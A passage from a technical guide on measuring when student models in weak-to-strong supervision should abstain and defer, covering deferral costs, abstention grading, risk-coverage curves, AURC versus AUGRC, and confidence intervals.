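Student A is better at flagging the supervisor's errors by all three rates, which always rank two students the same way when they abstain equally often. But Student B is better at avoiding its own errors. B gives 30 wrong answers among the 800 items it answers, and A gives 70. Each student would be wrong on 170 items if it answered everything, and B abstains on 140 of these while A abstains on 100. Much of A's high recall comes from abstaining on 70 items where it would have corrected the supervisor. B abstains on only 10 such items. B also abstains on 40 of the 50 items where it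 would have been wrong and the supervisor was right, and the false-abstention rate counts these against it.

The rows on what the student would have answered require an answer to every item, including those on which the student abstains. If the student outputs probabilities, the experimenter can use its more probable label. If it writes text, the experimenter has to run it again without the option of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, obtained such answers by telling models never to abstain and to guess if unsure.

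The forced answer may differ from the one the model gives when it is free to abstain. Moon scored the same decisions with both kinds of answer, on a scale where always answering correctly earns 1. For 12 versions of small open models, the two average scores differed by at most 0.003, but for one larger model they were 0.734 and 0.777. Experimenters should therefore use the student's actual answers to calculate selective risk and the forced ones only for the items it declined.

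### Who decides the items that are left

Selective risk excludes the 200 abstained items, but someone still has to decide them. The table gives the total error over all 1,000 items under three arrangements, assuming the expert is always right.

| Arrangement | No abstention | Random | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert decides abstained items, student the rest | 17% | 13.6% | 7% | 3% |
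| Weak supervisor decides abstained items, student the rest | 17% | 19.6% | 22% | 14% |
| Expert decides abstained items, weak supervisor the rest | 30% | 24% | 15% | 19% |

When an expert answers the items a student abstains on, both students' abstentions reduce errors, and B's reduce them more. When the weak supervisor answers them instead, A's abstentions increase errors. Returning an item to the supervisor removes an error if only the supervisor is right and adds one if only the student is right. A's abstentions remove 20 errors and add 70, so the total rises from 170 to 220. B's remove 40 and add 10, so the total falls from 170 to 140.

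Under this arrangement, abstention precision is the supervisor's error rate on the items returned to it. A's precision of 75% means the supervisor gets three quarters of those items wrong, while A would have got half of them wrong. The ideal student would return only the 50 items that it gets wrong and the supervisor gets right, which would lower the total error to 12% but give the student a supervisor-error recall of zero.

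A is the better choice only in the last row, where the supervisor's labels are kept unless the student abstains. If those labels were used to train another model, A would leave 150 wrong labels in the training data and B would leave 190.

Real experts also make mistakes. If the expert is wrong on a share $q$ of the abstained items, the total error is $(70 + 200q)/1000$ with A and $(30 + 200q)/1000$ with B. Abstaining reduces the error as long as $q$ is below the student's own error rate on those items, which is 50% for A and 70% for B. The abstained items are probably harder than average, so the expert's overall error rate is likely to underestimate $q$.

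The same comparison applies to single items. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) state that when all errors are equally bad, the optimal rule is to defer only if the person is more likely to be right than the model's most probable answer. They prove that following this rule requires probabilities fine-grained enough to identify where the person is better and where the model is. This becomes impossible when the person relies on information that the system can't observe.

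A small-model supervisor usually has no information that the student lacks, because both read the same text. But to decide when to abstain, the student still needs an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy on similar items as well as its own confidence. A student that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if the supervisor is right on half of such items, and return the item to the supervisor if the supervisor is right on 80% of them.

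A student with 50% recall can therefore be useful in one deployment and harmful in another, so anyone reporting the score has to specify the recipient.

### Putting a price on abstention

Total error still treats abstention as free, although an expert's time costs money and delays the decision. To include this, let $E_s$ be the number of wrong answers the student gives, $E_r$ the number of abstained items that the recipient gets wrong, $a$ the number of abstentions and $h$ the cost of handling one abstention as a fraction of the cost of one error. The cost per item is

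$$C = \frac{E_s + E_r + h\,a}{n}$$

This is the learning-to-defer loss of Madras and colleagues with a penalty added for handling each abstention. If handling ten abstentions counts as much as one error ($h = 0.1$), sending the items to a perfect expert gives a loss per item of 0.09 with A and 0.05 with B, against 0.17 without abstention. With the perfect expert, A's abstentions reduce the loss when $h$ is below 0.5, and B's when $h$ is below 0.7. If the weak supervisor receives the items instead, B's abstentions reduce the loss only when $h$ is below 0.15, and A's never do.

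A and B abstain equally often, so the fee doesn't change their order, but it can when abstention rates differ. A student that abstained on only 100 items, 80 of which it would have got wrong, would make 90 errors on the rest. If the expert were perfect, this student would beat B once $h$ exceeded 0.6.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a model on the combined loss of machine and expert. In the experiments in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the penalty for deferring counts only the expert's errors in one version and adds a base cost for consulting the expert in another. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers companies deploying AI agents, treats human review as part of the system under evaluation and selects the cheapest oversight policy that meets a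 reliability target. This is a sensible way to use $C$ if an organisation can say how many errors it will accept but not what each one costs.

Most abstention tests don't specify a recipient for the cases a model abstains on, and instead give every abstention the same fixed value. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that this is the special case in which the recipient's loss is constant, as it is with a perfect expert.

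Moon's score is of this kind. If abstaining is worth a share $t$ of a correct answer, then

$$U_t = \frac{n_{\text{correct}} - \frac{t}{1-t}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}{n}$$

where always abstaining scores 0. At $t = 0.75$, one wrong answer cancels three correct ones, and the scores are 0.32 without abstention, 0.52 for A and 0.68 for B. At $t = 0.5$, they are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.74. A gains nothing at this price because it would have been right on exactly half of the items it declined.

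Some training methods reward a correct answer with 1 point, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that this reward also sets the break-even point at 50%. The reward trains the student to avoid its own errors, but not to consider whether the supervisor is right.

Experimenters should publish the counts behind the score, because they can't foresee everyone who might receive the declined items or every penalty that might apply to an abstention. For a yes/no task, eight counts are enough. They are the number of items the student answers and the number it declines for each combination of supervisor right or wrong and student right or wrong. Readers can use these counts to calculate every figure for the three arrangements above.

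### Recognising an abstention

The accuracy of these counts depends on the rule for identifying abstentions. Abstentions are easy to identify when the student outputs a probability, because the experimenter sets the cut-off. They are harder to identify when the student writes text, since it may pick an "I abstain" option, refuse in its own words, or give a heavily hedged answer.

An explicit abstention option is the easiest to count, but models differ widely in how readily they choose it. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question had four substantive options and "I abstain from answering". One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one.

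The models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time when the correct answer was present. Removing it raised abstention by an average of 5.05 percentage points, and the change was statistically significant for only two models after correcting for multiple tests. A model's abstention rate was therefore a poor indicator of whether it detected that the correct answer was missing.

The best model on this test, ChatGPT Astra, had an F1 score of 0.618. F1 is the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall. Wilcox and colleagues define recall as the number of warranted abstentions divided by the sum of that number and all wrong answers, including wrong answers to questions with a correct option. Half the questions lacked a correct option, so a model that always abstained would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than ChatGPT Astra's.

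The definition also means that their recall can't be compared with recall as usually defined. Suppose a model gets 100 questions that have no correct option, abstains on 30 and answers the other 70. It also gives wrong answers to 30 questions that do have a correct option. Its recall is 30% by the usual definition and 23% by theirs.

The wording of the prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the stakes do. Moon tested a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state the scoring rule in the prompt. The prompt tells the model that an abstention earns a fraction $t$ of the credit for a correct answer, and that it should abstain if its chance of being right is below $t$. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions. At $t = 0.75$, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line asking for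 only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

But with that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although the higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. The models also barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

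High abstention was sometimes reasonable, because the models were right on only about 47% of the questions when forced to answer. But at $t = 0.5$, they answered just 7% with the extra line. Moon also used true labels from the same questions to calibrate each model's confidence in its answer, then applied the threshold to the calibrated probability outside the model. Under this policy, the models answered 46% of the questions, and all 12 scored higher.

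Training a model to abstain did not remove its sensitivity to wording. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered about 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to 93% or 94%. Experimenters should therefore fix the full prompt in advance and repeat the test with at least one rewording.

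Researchers must decide whether a hedged answer counts as an abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers as abstentions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI agents, also counts cases where an agent blocks the problematic step of a task and completes the safe ones. However, "indeterminate" may be the correct verdict on a medical case, and *READY or Not* distinguishes such a verdict from the decision to send a case to a human.

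In a deferral experiment, it is natural to count a reply as an abstention only if it would cause someone else to decide the item. If the software forwards only replies that contain "I abstain", a "yes" that expresses doubt still counts as a "yes".

Moon's results show how much this choice can matter. One rule used a language model to judge the content of the whole reply, and the other searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". For RL-Zero General, a reasoning version of the open model OLMo 3, the first rule counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the second counted 1%. In the running example, these rates would mean 200 or 10 abstentions, limiting supervisor-error recall to at most 67% or 3%, respectively.

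Moon did not resolve the difference for this model. In an audit of 240 random replies from the 12 main model versions, the language model's grades matched human-checked labels on 97.1% of replies, and the phrase-based method's grades matched on 83.8%. In three of the four model families, most abstentions were not stated in the first sentence. The language model was therefore much better at finding doubt in the text, but the phrase-based method may be closer to what a simple deferral system would act on.

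### Errors made by the grader

AbstentionBench uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify abstentions. On a hand-labelled sample, Llama was 88% accurate, found 83% of the real abstentions and had a precision of 86%. These figures imply that it mistakes about 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions. GPT-4o was more precise (96%) but found only 77% of the real abstentions.

If it made errors at those rates on Student A's replies, regardless of whether the supervisor was right, it would report about 236 abstentions instead of 200. A's measured recall would fall only from 50% to 46%, but its precision would fall from 75% to 58% and its false-abstention rate would double to 14%. The false-abstention rate worsens most because A answers 650 of the 700 items outside the region, so misreading even a small share of those answers as abstentions adds many false abstentions.

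The AbstentionBench grader is also given the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain, along with a warning that the label may be noisy. A grader that relied on the label would record more abstentions where they were warranted and fewer elsewhere, making the model look better on both recall and precision. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a nearly identical prompt but gives the grader only the question and the reply. Experimenters who count abstentions against supervisor errors should do the same and also hide the supervisor's label.

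*AgentAbstain* used a better grader, which disagreed with the majority of human raters on only 4 of 200 replies. In all four cases, it labeled an ordinary response as an abstention. The grader had gone through three major rounds of checking, and its instructions described what counted as abstention in each kind of scenario.

Broken output needs its own category, separate from abstention. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the scoring program could not read one model's function-call format. It counted the lack of a readable call as a correct abstention and reported an abstention accuracy of 97.5%, which the paper excludes from its comparison. Moon found a similar problem with an intermediate version of a small model. Nearly all its replies hit the length limit, the grader counted many of the unfinished ones as abstentions, and the model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining.

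### AbstentionBench and later results

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out essential information. For example, a model can't say how much of a drug to give a dog if the dose depends on the dog's weight and the user doesn't provide it. The benchmark also contains answerable questions, so it can measure precision as well as recall. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was generally high.

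In tests of 20 models, mostly from 2024, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Larger models were hardly better. Accuracy also predicted abstention poorly. More accurate models tended to abstain more often on incomplete math problems, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

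Training models to reason at length made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. This creates another problem for coding abstentions, because a grader that reads the reasoning as well as the final reply finds more uncertainty but has lower precision.

Newer models show the same weak link with accuracy. Pan and colleagues ran three of them on AbstentionBench. On math problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every answerable question correctly but abstained on only 62.3% of the unanswerable ones. On questions with outdated answers, accuracy and recall ranked the models in opposite orders:

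| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 81.8% | 19.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 35.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% | 73.2% | 77.4% |

The percentages are consistent with only 44 answerable and 56 unanswerable questions, so the differences in accuracy are uncertain. However, the gap in recall between Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

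A later study also supports the finding that reasoning training harms abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on AbstentionBench and on math problems with a missing quantity. All the models were worse than the 83 people in the analysis at recognising unanswerable questions, even though the prompt warned the models that information might be missing. The gap between answering and abstaining was wider in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts. Rewarding models for stopping once they had established whether information was missing improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

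*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models an image and instructions for a robot, and GPT 5.4 also abstained less when it reasoned more.

All of these benchmarks use only the question to decide whether an abstention is warranted. AbstentionBench marks an unanswerable question the same way for every model, and Wilcox and colleagues mark a question by whether its options include the right answer. In a weak-to-strong experiment, every item has an answer, so the AbstentionBench criterion would count all 200 of Student A's abstentions and all 200 of Student B's as mistakes. The supervisor-error region depends on the supervisor, so replacing the supervisor can turn a false abstention into a useful one even if the question and the student stay the same. A model's recall on AbstentionBench is therefore weak evidence of its supervisor-error recall. The results on reasoning are still a good reason to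 measure abstention again after any further training of the student, because training that improves its answers may make it less likely to abstain.

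## Drawing and comparing risk-coverage curves

Students A and B each abstained on 200 of the 1,000 items. If a student gives a confidence score for every answer, the experimenter can later calculate its error rate at any other abstention rate. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (the student's error rate on the items it answers) against coverage (the share of items it answers) across all abstention rates.

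### Ten items by hand

The experimenter sorts the items by the student's confidence, highest first, and calculates the selective risk, which is the share of answers that are wrong, as if the student had answered only the top item, then the top two, and so on. If the student's third, seventh and tenth most confident answers are wrong, the selective risk is 1/3 after three answers, 2/7 after seven and 3/10 after ten.

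| Items answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Wrong so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which is the mean of the selective risks at every coverage:

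$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{wrong answers among the top } k}{k}$$

The AURC here is 0.20, and lower is better. A random ranking has an expected risk of 30% at every coverage, so its expected curve is flat and its expected AURC is 0.30. A perfect ranking puts the seven right answers first and has an AURC of 0.065.

For a large test set and a student with accuracy $a$, the area under the risk-coverage curve is $1-a$ for random ranking and $1-a+a\ln a$ for perfect ranking. In the running example, where the student is 83% accurate, these areas are 0.17 and 0.015.

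The perfect curve also shows which targets are out of reach. For a model with accuracy $a$, the curve's risk is zero up to coverage $a$ and $1-a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this curve as the reference for real models. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to eight small language models diagnosing very rare diseases. The models' first suggestion was right in at most 4.6% of cases, so even if the best model had ranked its answers perfectly and kept only the top 10%, more than half of those would have been wrong.

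The confidences affect the curve only through their order. If a student's confidences of 99% and 80% become 90% and 60%, the curve stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot find that recalibration does little to improve selective prediction, because it usually preserves the order.

Students that state their confidence in words or round numbers produce many ties, which need care when drawing the curve. Suppose a student gives 400 of the 1,000 items a confidence of 100%, and 12 of those answers are wrong. No threshold can separate the 400, so the real point with the lowest coverage is at 40% coverage and 3% risk. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing program split such ties arbitrarily, which added noise. Another let the risk drop to zero at coverages below that point, which favoured methods with many ties at the highest confidence. The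 paper instead extends the risk at that point to zero coverage, because answering a random part of the 400 would still give an expected risk of 3%.

### The weight of confident errors

A wrong answer near the top of the confidence ranking raises selective risk at almost every coverage, and most at low coverage, where few other answers dilute it. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, express AURC as a weighted error rate. In a large test set, a wrong answer with higher confidence than a share $G$ of all answers has weight $-\ln(1-G)$. With 1,000 items, an error ranked first adds about 0.0075 to AURC, roughly eleven times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking.

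Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is excessive. They propose replacing selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the wrong answers given by the number of all items instead of the number answered. The area under that curve is the AUGRC. For right-or-wrong scoring, it depends only on accuracy and on AUROC, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

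$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

At 83% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.80 gives an AUGRC of about 0.043. Random ranking, with an AUROC of 0.5, gives 0.085, and perfect ranking gives 0.014. This means that if someone chose the coverage at random, the student would on average give wrong answers to 43, 85 or 14 of the 1,000 items, respectively.

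Traub and colleagues use a toy example with 20 predictions to show how the two areas can disagree. Ten are enough:

| Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 10 | 70% | 0.667 | 0.201 | 0.115 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| 4, 5, 6, 10 | 60% | 0.625 | 0.269 | 0.170 |

The rankings in the first two rows have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the second has an error at the top, which makes its AURC worse than random. The third ranking has lower accuracy and AUROC than the second but a better AURC, and it comes last on AUGRC.

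This also happens with real models. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and poorer ranking. The other method made 446 errors, but four very confident ones caused the first four peaks in its risk curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

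That last detail matters for weak-to-strong experiments, where wrong reference labels collect in the supervisor-error region. If a strong student confidently gives the right answer to an item with a wrong label, the answer counts as a high-confidence error, which carries the largest penalty in AURC.

### The case for AURC

Several researchers defend AURC, though partly against alternatives other than AUGRC. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued against AUROC in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*. They took an image classifier's 10,000 predictions and turned the 300 least confident correct answers into errors. The altered model was no better at any threshold, but its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors were easy to detect. AURC correctly got worse. This is a good argument against using AUROC alone, but not against AUGRC, since adding errors without changing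 the ranking can't reduce generalized risk.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a better defence of AURC by showing that it is the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. AURC therefore describes the risk to someone relying on an answer the student chose to give, whereas AUGRC describes how many errors get through per item submitted. If people will use only the small share of answers in which the student is most confident, errors among those answers are the most harmful, and it is reasonable to weight them heavily.

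Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), who build on AURC in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, note that it gives extremely large weights to confident items whose relative order usually means little. Their training loss stops the weight from growing once confidence passes a chosen level.

AUGRC is the better default for comparing students because its result rarely depends on a handful of items. The most confident errors are still worth inspecting individually, since they may come from broken items or be the mistakes a supervisor is least likely to question. AURC is better when coverage will be low and the reference labels are clean.

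If the likely coverage is known, neither full area is ideal. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a policy can have the better area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet be worse at 80%. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range. The experimenter should fix that range in advance, because the choice can change the result. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a claim that one sign of reliable reasoning beats simpler ones. For one model-dataset pair, the claim held for coverages up to 73.7% but not for the full curve.

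### Why weak labels can't score the curve

Scoring a curve against weak labels, like setting a threshold with them, counts the student's 180 corrections as mistakes and its 120 copied errors as correct answers.

Suppose the student's confidence is perfect, so that all 830 right answers rank above all 170 wrong ones. Measured against the weak labels, its risk at 83% coverage would be 180/830, or 21.7%, barely below the 23% at full coverage. By the same labels, its AUROC would be 0.53, close to chance.

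Suppose instead that the student is most confident wherever it agrees with the supervisor. Its AUROC would be 1 against the weak labels but 0.54 against the true answers, so anyone using the weak labels to choose between these students would pick the one that learned to predict its supervisor.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found a similar distortion in automatic grading. They tested eight measures of uncertainty with seven grading methods, and the ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Answer length alone was a competitive measure of uncertainty when the graders used word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when the graders were language models, which agreed better with people. The distortion arose because answer length affected both the uncertainty measures and the graders' mistakes.

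Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared influence biases AUROC, while grading errors unrelated to confidence favour no method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that even random label errors bias the AUROC value itself. But a supervisor's errors are not random in this sense, because the student trained on the supervisor's labels, which helped shape its confidence.

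### Separate curves for the supervisor-error region

A good curve for the whole test set can hide a useless one inside the supervisor-error region. Suppose Student C makes the usual 170 mistakes, 120 of them inside the region, and reports high, medium or low confidence.

| Confidence levels answered | All items | Outside the region | Inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium and low | 17% of 1,000 wrong | 7.1% of 700 wrong | 40% of 300 wrong |
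| High and medium | 10% of 800 wrong | 3.1% of 650 wrong | 40% of 150 wrong |
| High only | 4.5% of 550 wrong | 1.0% of 500 wrong | 40% of 50 wrong |

Inside the region, the student is wrong 40% of the time at every confidence level, so its confidence doesn't help identify errors there. Overall risk still falls from 17% to 4.5% as coverage falls, partly because the student's errors outside the region tend to have low confidence, and partly because the region makes up 30% of all items but only 9% of the high-confidence ones.

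Student C's overall AUROC of 0.78 is fairly normal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 for one well-known method across 30 combinations of model and task. But Student C's AUROC is 0.89 outside the region and 0.5 inside it. AUROC compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and only about 15% of those pairs have both answers inside the region, so the pairs inside it have little effect on the overall AUROC.

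*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It asked models each question repeatedly and tested whether certainty distinguished right attempts from wrong ones. The overall AUROC for one certainty measure was 0.80, but among attempts at the same question it was 0.58. About 99% of the pairs of right and wrong attempts that the overall AUROC compares came from different questions, so the overall figure mostly measured whether the model was more certain on easier questions.

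Risk can also rise as a model abstains more, which is worse than a flat curve. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, drew separate curves for groups on which misleading patterns in the training data cause errors. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because its more confident answers there were more often wrong. On a language task where negation words were the misleading clue, halving the coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. A supervisor that consistently misreads negations could create the same kind of group in a weak-to-strong experiment.

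Jones and colleagues also provide a reference curve. At each threshold, the curve keeps the model's total numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. At 80% coverage, Student C gives 720 of its 830 right answers and 80 of its 170 wrong ones. At the same proportions, it would give about 156 right and 56 wrong answers inside the region, for a risk of about 27%. Its actual risk there is 40%, so much of its apparent skill at choosing which items to answer is missing inside the region. With a perfect ranking, Student C could have answered as many items there (150) without an error, since it has 180 right answers in the region.

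The plot should also show coverage within each group. At 80% overall coverage, Student C answers 93% of the items outside the region but 50% of those inside. Large differences in coverage do not always reflect large differences in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' method for selecting reliable diagnoses selected none of the diagnoses for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, though these were right 19.4% of the time, compared with 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings.

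Disputed reference labels can also flatten the curve inside the region. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested small models on grading decisions that three people had labelled. Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.88 where the labellers were unanimous and 0.62 where they split two to one. A flat curve is therefore stronger evidence against the student if the experimenter has already audited the labels in the region.

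### Students with different accuracy

A more accurate student has a lower curve even if it is no better at knowing when to abstain. For example, a student that is 92% accurate but whose confidence is random has an AUGRC of 0.040, slightly better than the 0.043 of a student that is 83% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.80. The first student may well be more useful, but its AUGRC is not evidence that it abstains well. Since weak-to-strong training methods aim to raise accuracy, almost any successful method will appear to improve abstention by this measure.

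A common correction is to subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. The result, called excess AURC, still depends on accuracy. For a random ranking at accuracy $a$, it equals $-a\ln a$, which is 0.155 at 83% accuracy and 0.077 at 92%, even though the ranking is equally uninformative in both cases. Subtracting the AUGRC of a perfect ranking from the measured AUGRC and dividing by $a(1-a)$ gives exactly $1-\text{AUROC}$.

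The simplest solution is to report accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC together. Accuracy shows how many errors there are to avoid, AUROC shows how well confidence separates those errors from correct answers, and AUGRC combines the two. AUROC alone could mislead, as in Ding and colleagues' example, where adding easily spotted errors improved it.

Comparisons at matched accuracy are cleaner still. To compare confidence signals, the experimenter can keep one student's answers fixed and rank them by each signal in turn. To compare two training methods, the experimenter can pick versions of the students with nearly equal accuracy on the threshold set. This selection uses true labels, so the comparison can only help to explain a result. Ding and colleagues prove that, at equal accuracy, one student's risk-coverage curve is at least as good as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their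 ROC curves. The choice of summary metric therefore matters mainly when the curves cross.

### Supervisor-error recall at every coverage

The risk curve measures how well the student avoids its own errors. The experimenter should plot supervisor-error recall against coverage beside this curve, using the same ranking, to show how well the student flags the supervisor's errors.

Random abstention gives a recall of $1-c$ at coverage $c$. With 300 supervisor errors in 1,000 items, the highest possible recall is $(1-c)/0.3$ down to 70% coverage, where it reaches 100%.

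| Coverage | Random recall | Student C's recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 55% | 45% | 83% | 100% |

Student C does well here even though its risk curve is flat inside the region. It is generally less confident on items the supervisor gets wrong, so it abstains on many of them, but within that group its confidence doesn't separate the items it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. Readers need both plots to see this.

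No ranking can be perfect on both plots. If the student declined exactly its own 170 errors, its risk at 83% coverage would be zero, but its recall would be only 40% because it would decline only 120 of the 300 items in the region. If it instead declined all 300, its recall at 70% coverage would be 100%, but it would still make 50 errors on the 700 items it answered. Which curve matters more depends on who decides the declined items.

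### Intervals for a curve

Bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws new test sets from the original one, gives intervals around the curve. If the 1,000 items come from 500 questions, the experimenter draws 500 questions at random with replacement, adding all of a question's items each time it is drawn. The experimenter then sorts these items by confidence and recomputes the curves. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each coverage form the interval there. Questions about the same passage should also be drawn as a group.

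*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) follows this procedure with patients as the groups, since one patient can contribute several results. Grouping can widen the interval considerably. Jiang and colleagues used one diagnostic program's output to select the most confident 10% of 939 cases, and 29.0% of the selected diagnoses were right. Resampling by disease gave an interval of 17.7% to 42.7%, whereas treating the roughly 94 selected cases as independent would have given about 20% to 38%.

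To compare two students, the experimenter should use the same resampled questions for both and compute an interval for the difference between their results. The same questions tend to be hard for both students, so much of the random variation cancels out in the difference. Overlap between the students' separate intervals therefore doesn't show that they are equally good.

The left end of the curve is always the least certain. Student C's 40% risk on its 50 high-confidence answers inside the region has an interval of about 14 points either way, so the curve that looks flat could rise or fall there. The bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty where the student makes no errors. Zero errors in 50 answers is compatible with a true risk of up to about 6%, but resampling items that contain no errors will never produce one.

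Resampling items doesn't capture differences between training runs either, so the experimenter should train several students with different random seeds and draw a curve for each. Merging their answers into one ranking is a mistake, because a confidence of 80% may mean something different for each student. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns for this reason that the AURC of merged predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the separate AURCs.

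### Students without a threshold

A student that only answers or says "I don't know" has one coverage and one selective risk, so it is a single point on the plot. Students A and B would both be at 80% coverage, with risks of 8.75% and 3.75%. The fairest way to compare such a point with another student's curve is at the same coverage. A student that always abstains has no point, because its selective risk would be zero divided by zero.

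If the rival covers a different share of the items, the experimenter needs a price for errors, as in the earlier score $U_t$, which values an abstention at a share $t$ of a correct answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version that depends only on a student's position on the plot:

$$(1-t)\,U_t = \text{coverage}\times(1-\text{risk}-t)$$

At $t = 0.75$, Student B scores 0.17 on this scale. A rival with 60% coverage and 2% risk scores 0.138, despite its lower risk. At $t = 0.95$, the rival scores higher, with 0.018 to Student B's 0.010.

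An experimenter can also calculate a rough AUGRC from a single point by treating the student as having two levels of confidence, one for the items it answers and one for those it declines, and breaking ties within each level at random. This requires a forced answer to every declined item. The AUGRC is then 0.052 for Student A and 0.032 for Student B. The calculation leaves out any benefit from finer distinctions the students could make, so B's lead over the student with 0.043 is convincing, but A may trail that student only because of this omission.

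The models that Moon tested hardly responded to changes in the penalty stated in the prompt, so a separate confidence score is a better way to obtain more points on the curve. To get one, Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its earlier answer was correct and read the probability it gave to each of two option letters. Averaging over both orders of the options reduced the effect of their position. These scores were not reliable probabilities without recalibration, but ranking answers doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

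The resulting curve shows what using the score to decide when to abstain could achieve. The student may do something different when it is free to abstain, so the experimenter should plot the student's own point on the same graph. If that point lies well above the curve, the student's decisions to abstain make poor use of information it could provide when asked.

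## Testing whether confidence holds on harder items

People can set an abstention threshold only on items whose answers they can check, but they need it most on the others. Those are usually harder, and 95% confidence may correspond to a different accuracy on them. Better data could prevent such a distribution shift in most uses of machine learning, but here the shift is part of the problem, because people who could check a representative sample of the hard items would have much less need for weak supervision.

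An experimenter who has all the true answers can reproduce this situation by setting the threshold using true labels from only the easier items, then scoring the student on the harder ones.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

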